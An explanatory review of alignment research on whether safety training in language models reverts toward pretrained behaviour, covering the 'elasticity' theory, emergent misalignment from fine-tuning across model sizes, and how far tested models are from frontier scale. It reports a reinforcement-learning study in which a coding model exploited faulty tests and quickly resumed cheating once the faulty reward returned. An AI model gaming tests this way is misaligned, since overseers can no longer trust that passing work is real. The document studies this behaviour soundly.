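In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that aligned models tend to revert toward the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that larger models do so more strongly. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument is based on treating a language model as a way to compress text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean smaller files. A model with limited capacity can't compress all its training data perfectly. Training to minimise total bits gives priority to the largest dataset, because a small error there adds up over many more tokens.

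Suppose developers then train the model on a small amount of new data. Fitting it requires changes elsewhere, and these fall mainly on the smaller of the two older datasets. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, the change in compression on the alignment data is larger than the change on the pretraining data by a factor of about

k = (size of pretraining data)/(size of alignment data).

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, the ratio k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the pretraining spring is stiffer, so it stretches much less.

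The ratio k compares amounts of data and doesn't include the number of parameters. If anything, a larger model should have to sacrifice less because it has more capacity. The claim about size therefore rests on experiments. Ji and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models a desired behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then trained them on opposite examples. The desired behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

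The size comparison used Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and did not vary an anchoring penalty or the share of alignment data. The result could also have a simpler explanation, since larger models often learn more from each example and so might adopt any new behaviour faster, whether or not it resembles their pretraining. A stricter test would train models of different sizes toward two behaviours that require equally large changes, only one of which is close to what they learned in pretraining.

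#### Evidence from other experiments

The earlier experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong support only part of this account, because misalignment was as easy to reverse as safety training, and longer initial training made either behaviour quicker to relearn. Some of the apparent return to pretraining may therefore be a more general tendency to relearn earlier behaviour. Their formula has no separate term for model size, so it neither predicts nor rules out a stronger effect in larger models.

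Evidence on how model size affects emergent misalignment is also mixed. Kaczér and colleagues note that the original experiments produced it most reliably in GPT-4o, and much less clearly in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Later researchers produced it consistently in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters by training a very small adapter in only a few layers. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, however, only two open models became consistently more misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Small models can evidently become misaligned this way, but large models may be more susceptible to some kinds of fine-tuning.

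These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. Beigi and colleagues tested something similar in reinforcement learning by switching a programming model between faulty and accurate rewards. At about step 180, their 14-billion-parameter model exploited the faulty tests in 40% of attempts. When they replaced the faulty reward with an accurate one, the rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But the model was still almost as good as before at explaining how cheating solutions worked.

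After 80 steps with the accurate reward, the researchers restored the faulty one. The model was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, whereas this had taken 164 steps in the original run. Its good behaviour under the accurate reward was therefore not evidence that it had forgotten the exploit. Training on random rewards reduced the model's ability to explain exploits, but random rewards don't teach the intended task.

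The larger models in this study became better at explaining exploits, so they might also return to using them faster. This is a guess, because the researchers ran the reversal only on the 14-billion-parameter model. They also did not test whether a KL penalty or mixed training would have slowed the return.

### How far the tested models are from the frontier

The largest policy in these reinforcement learning comparisons had 32 billion parameters. The evidence on how penalties transfer covers only much smaller models, up to 6.9 billion parameters for a fixed KL coefficient and 3 billion for separately tuned coefficients. The elasticity experiments went up to 7 billion parameters, and the replay experiments to just over 1 billion.

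Developers of the most capable models usually don't publish parameter counts, but the largest open model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had 671 billion parameters. That is nearly 100 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Çağatan and Akgün trained with a KL penalty, and 21 times the size of the largest policy in the reinforcement learning comparisons. The widest of those comparisons covered only a 16-fold range, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, so using it to predict the behaviour of a model with 671 billion would mean extrapolating over a wider range than the experiment covered.

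Training runs can also differ in length as well as model size. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter policy for 400 steps, which took about four days on 32 GPUs. A longer run gives a policy more chances to find an exploit, and the 14-billion-parameter programming model found one only after 164 steps. A developer could separate the effects of size and run length by saving checkpoints throughout a run and comparing models of different sizes both after the same number of steps and at the same level of task performance.
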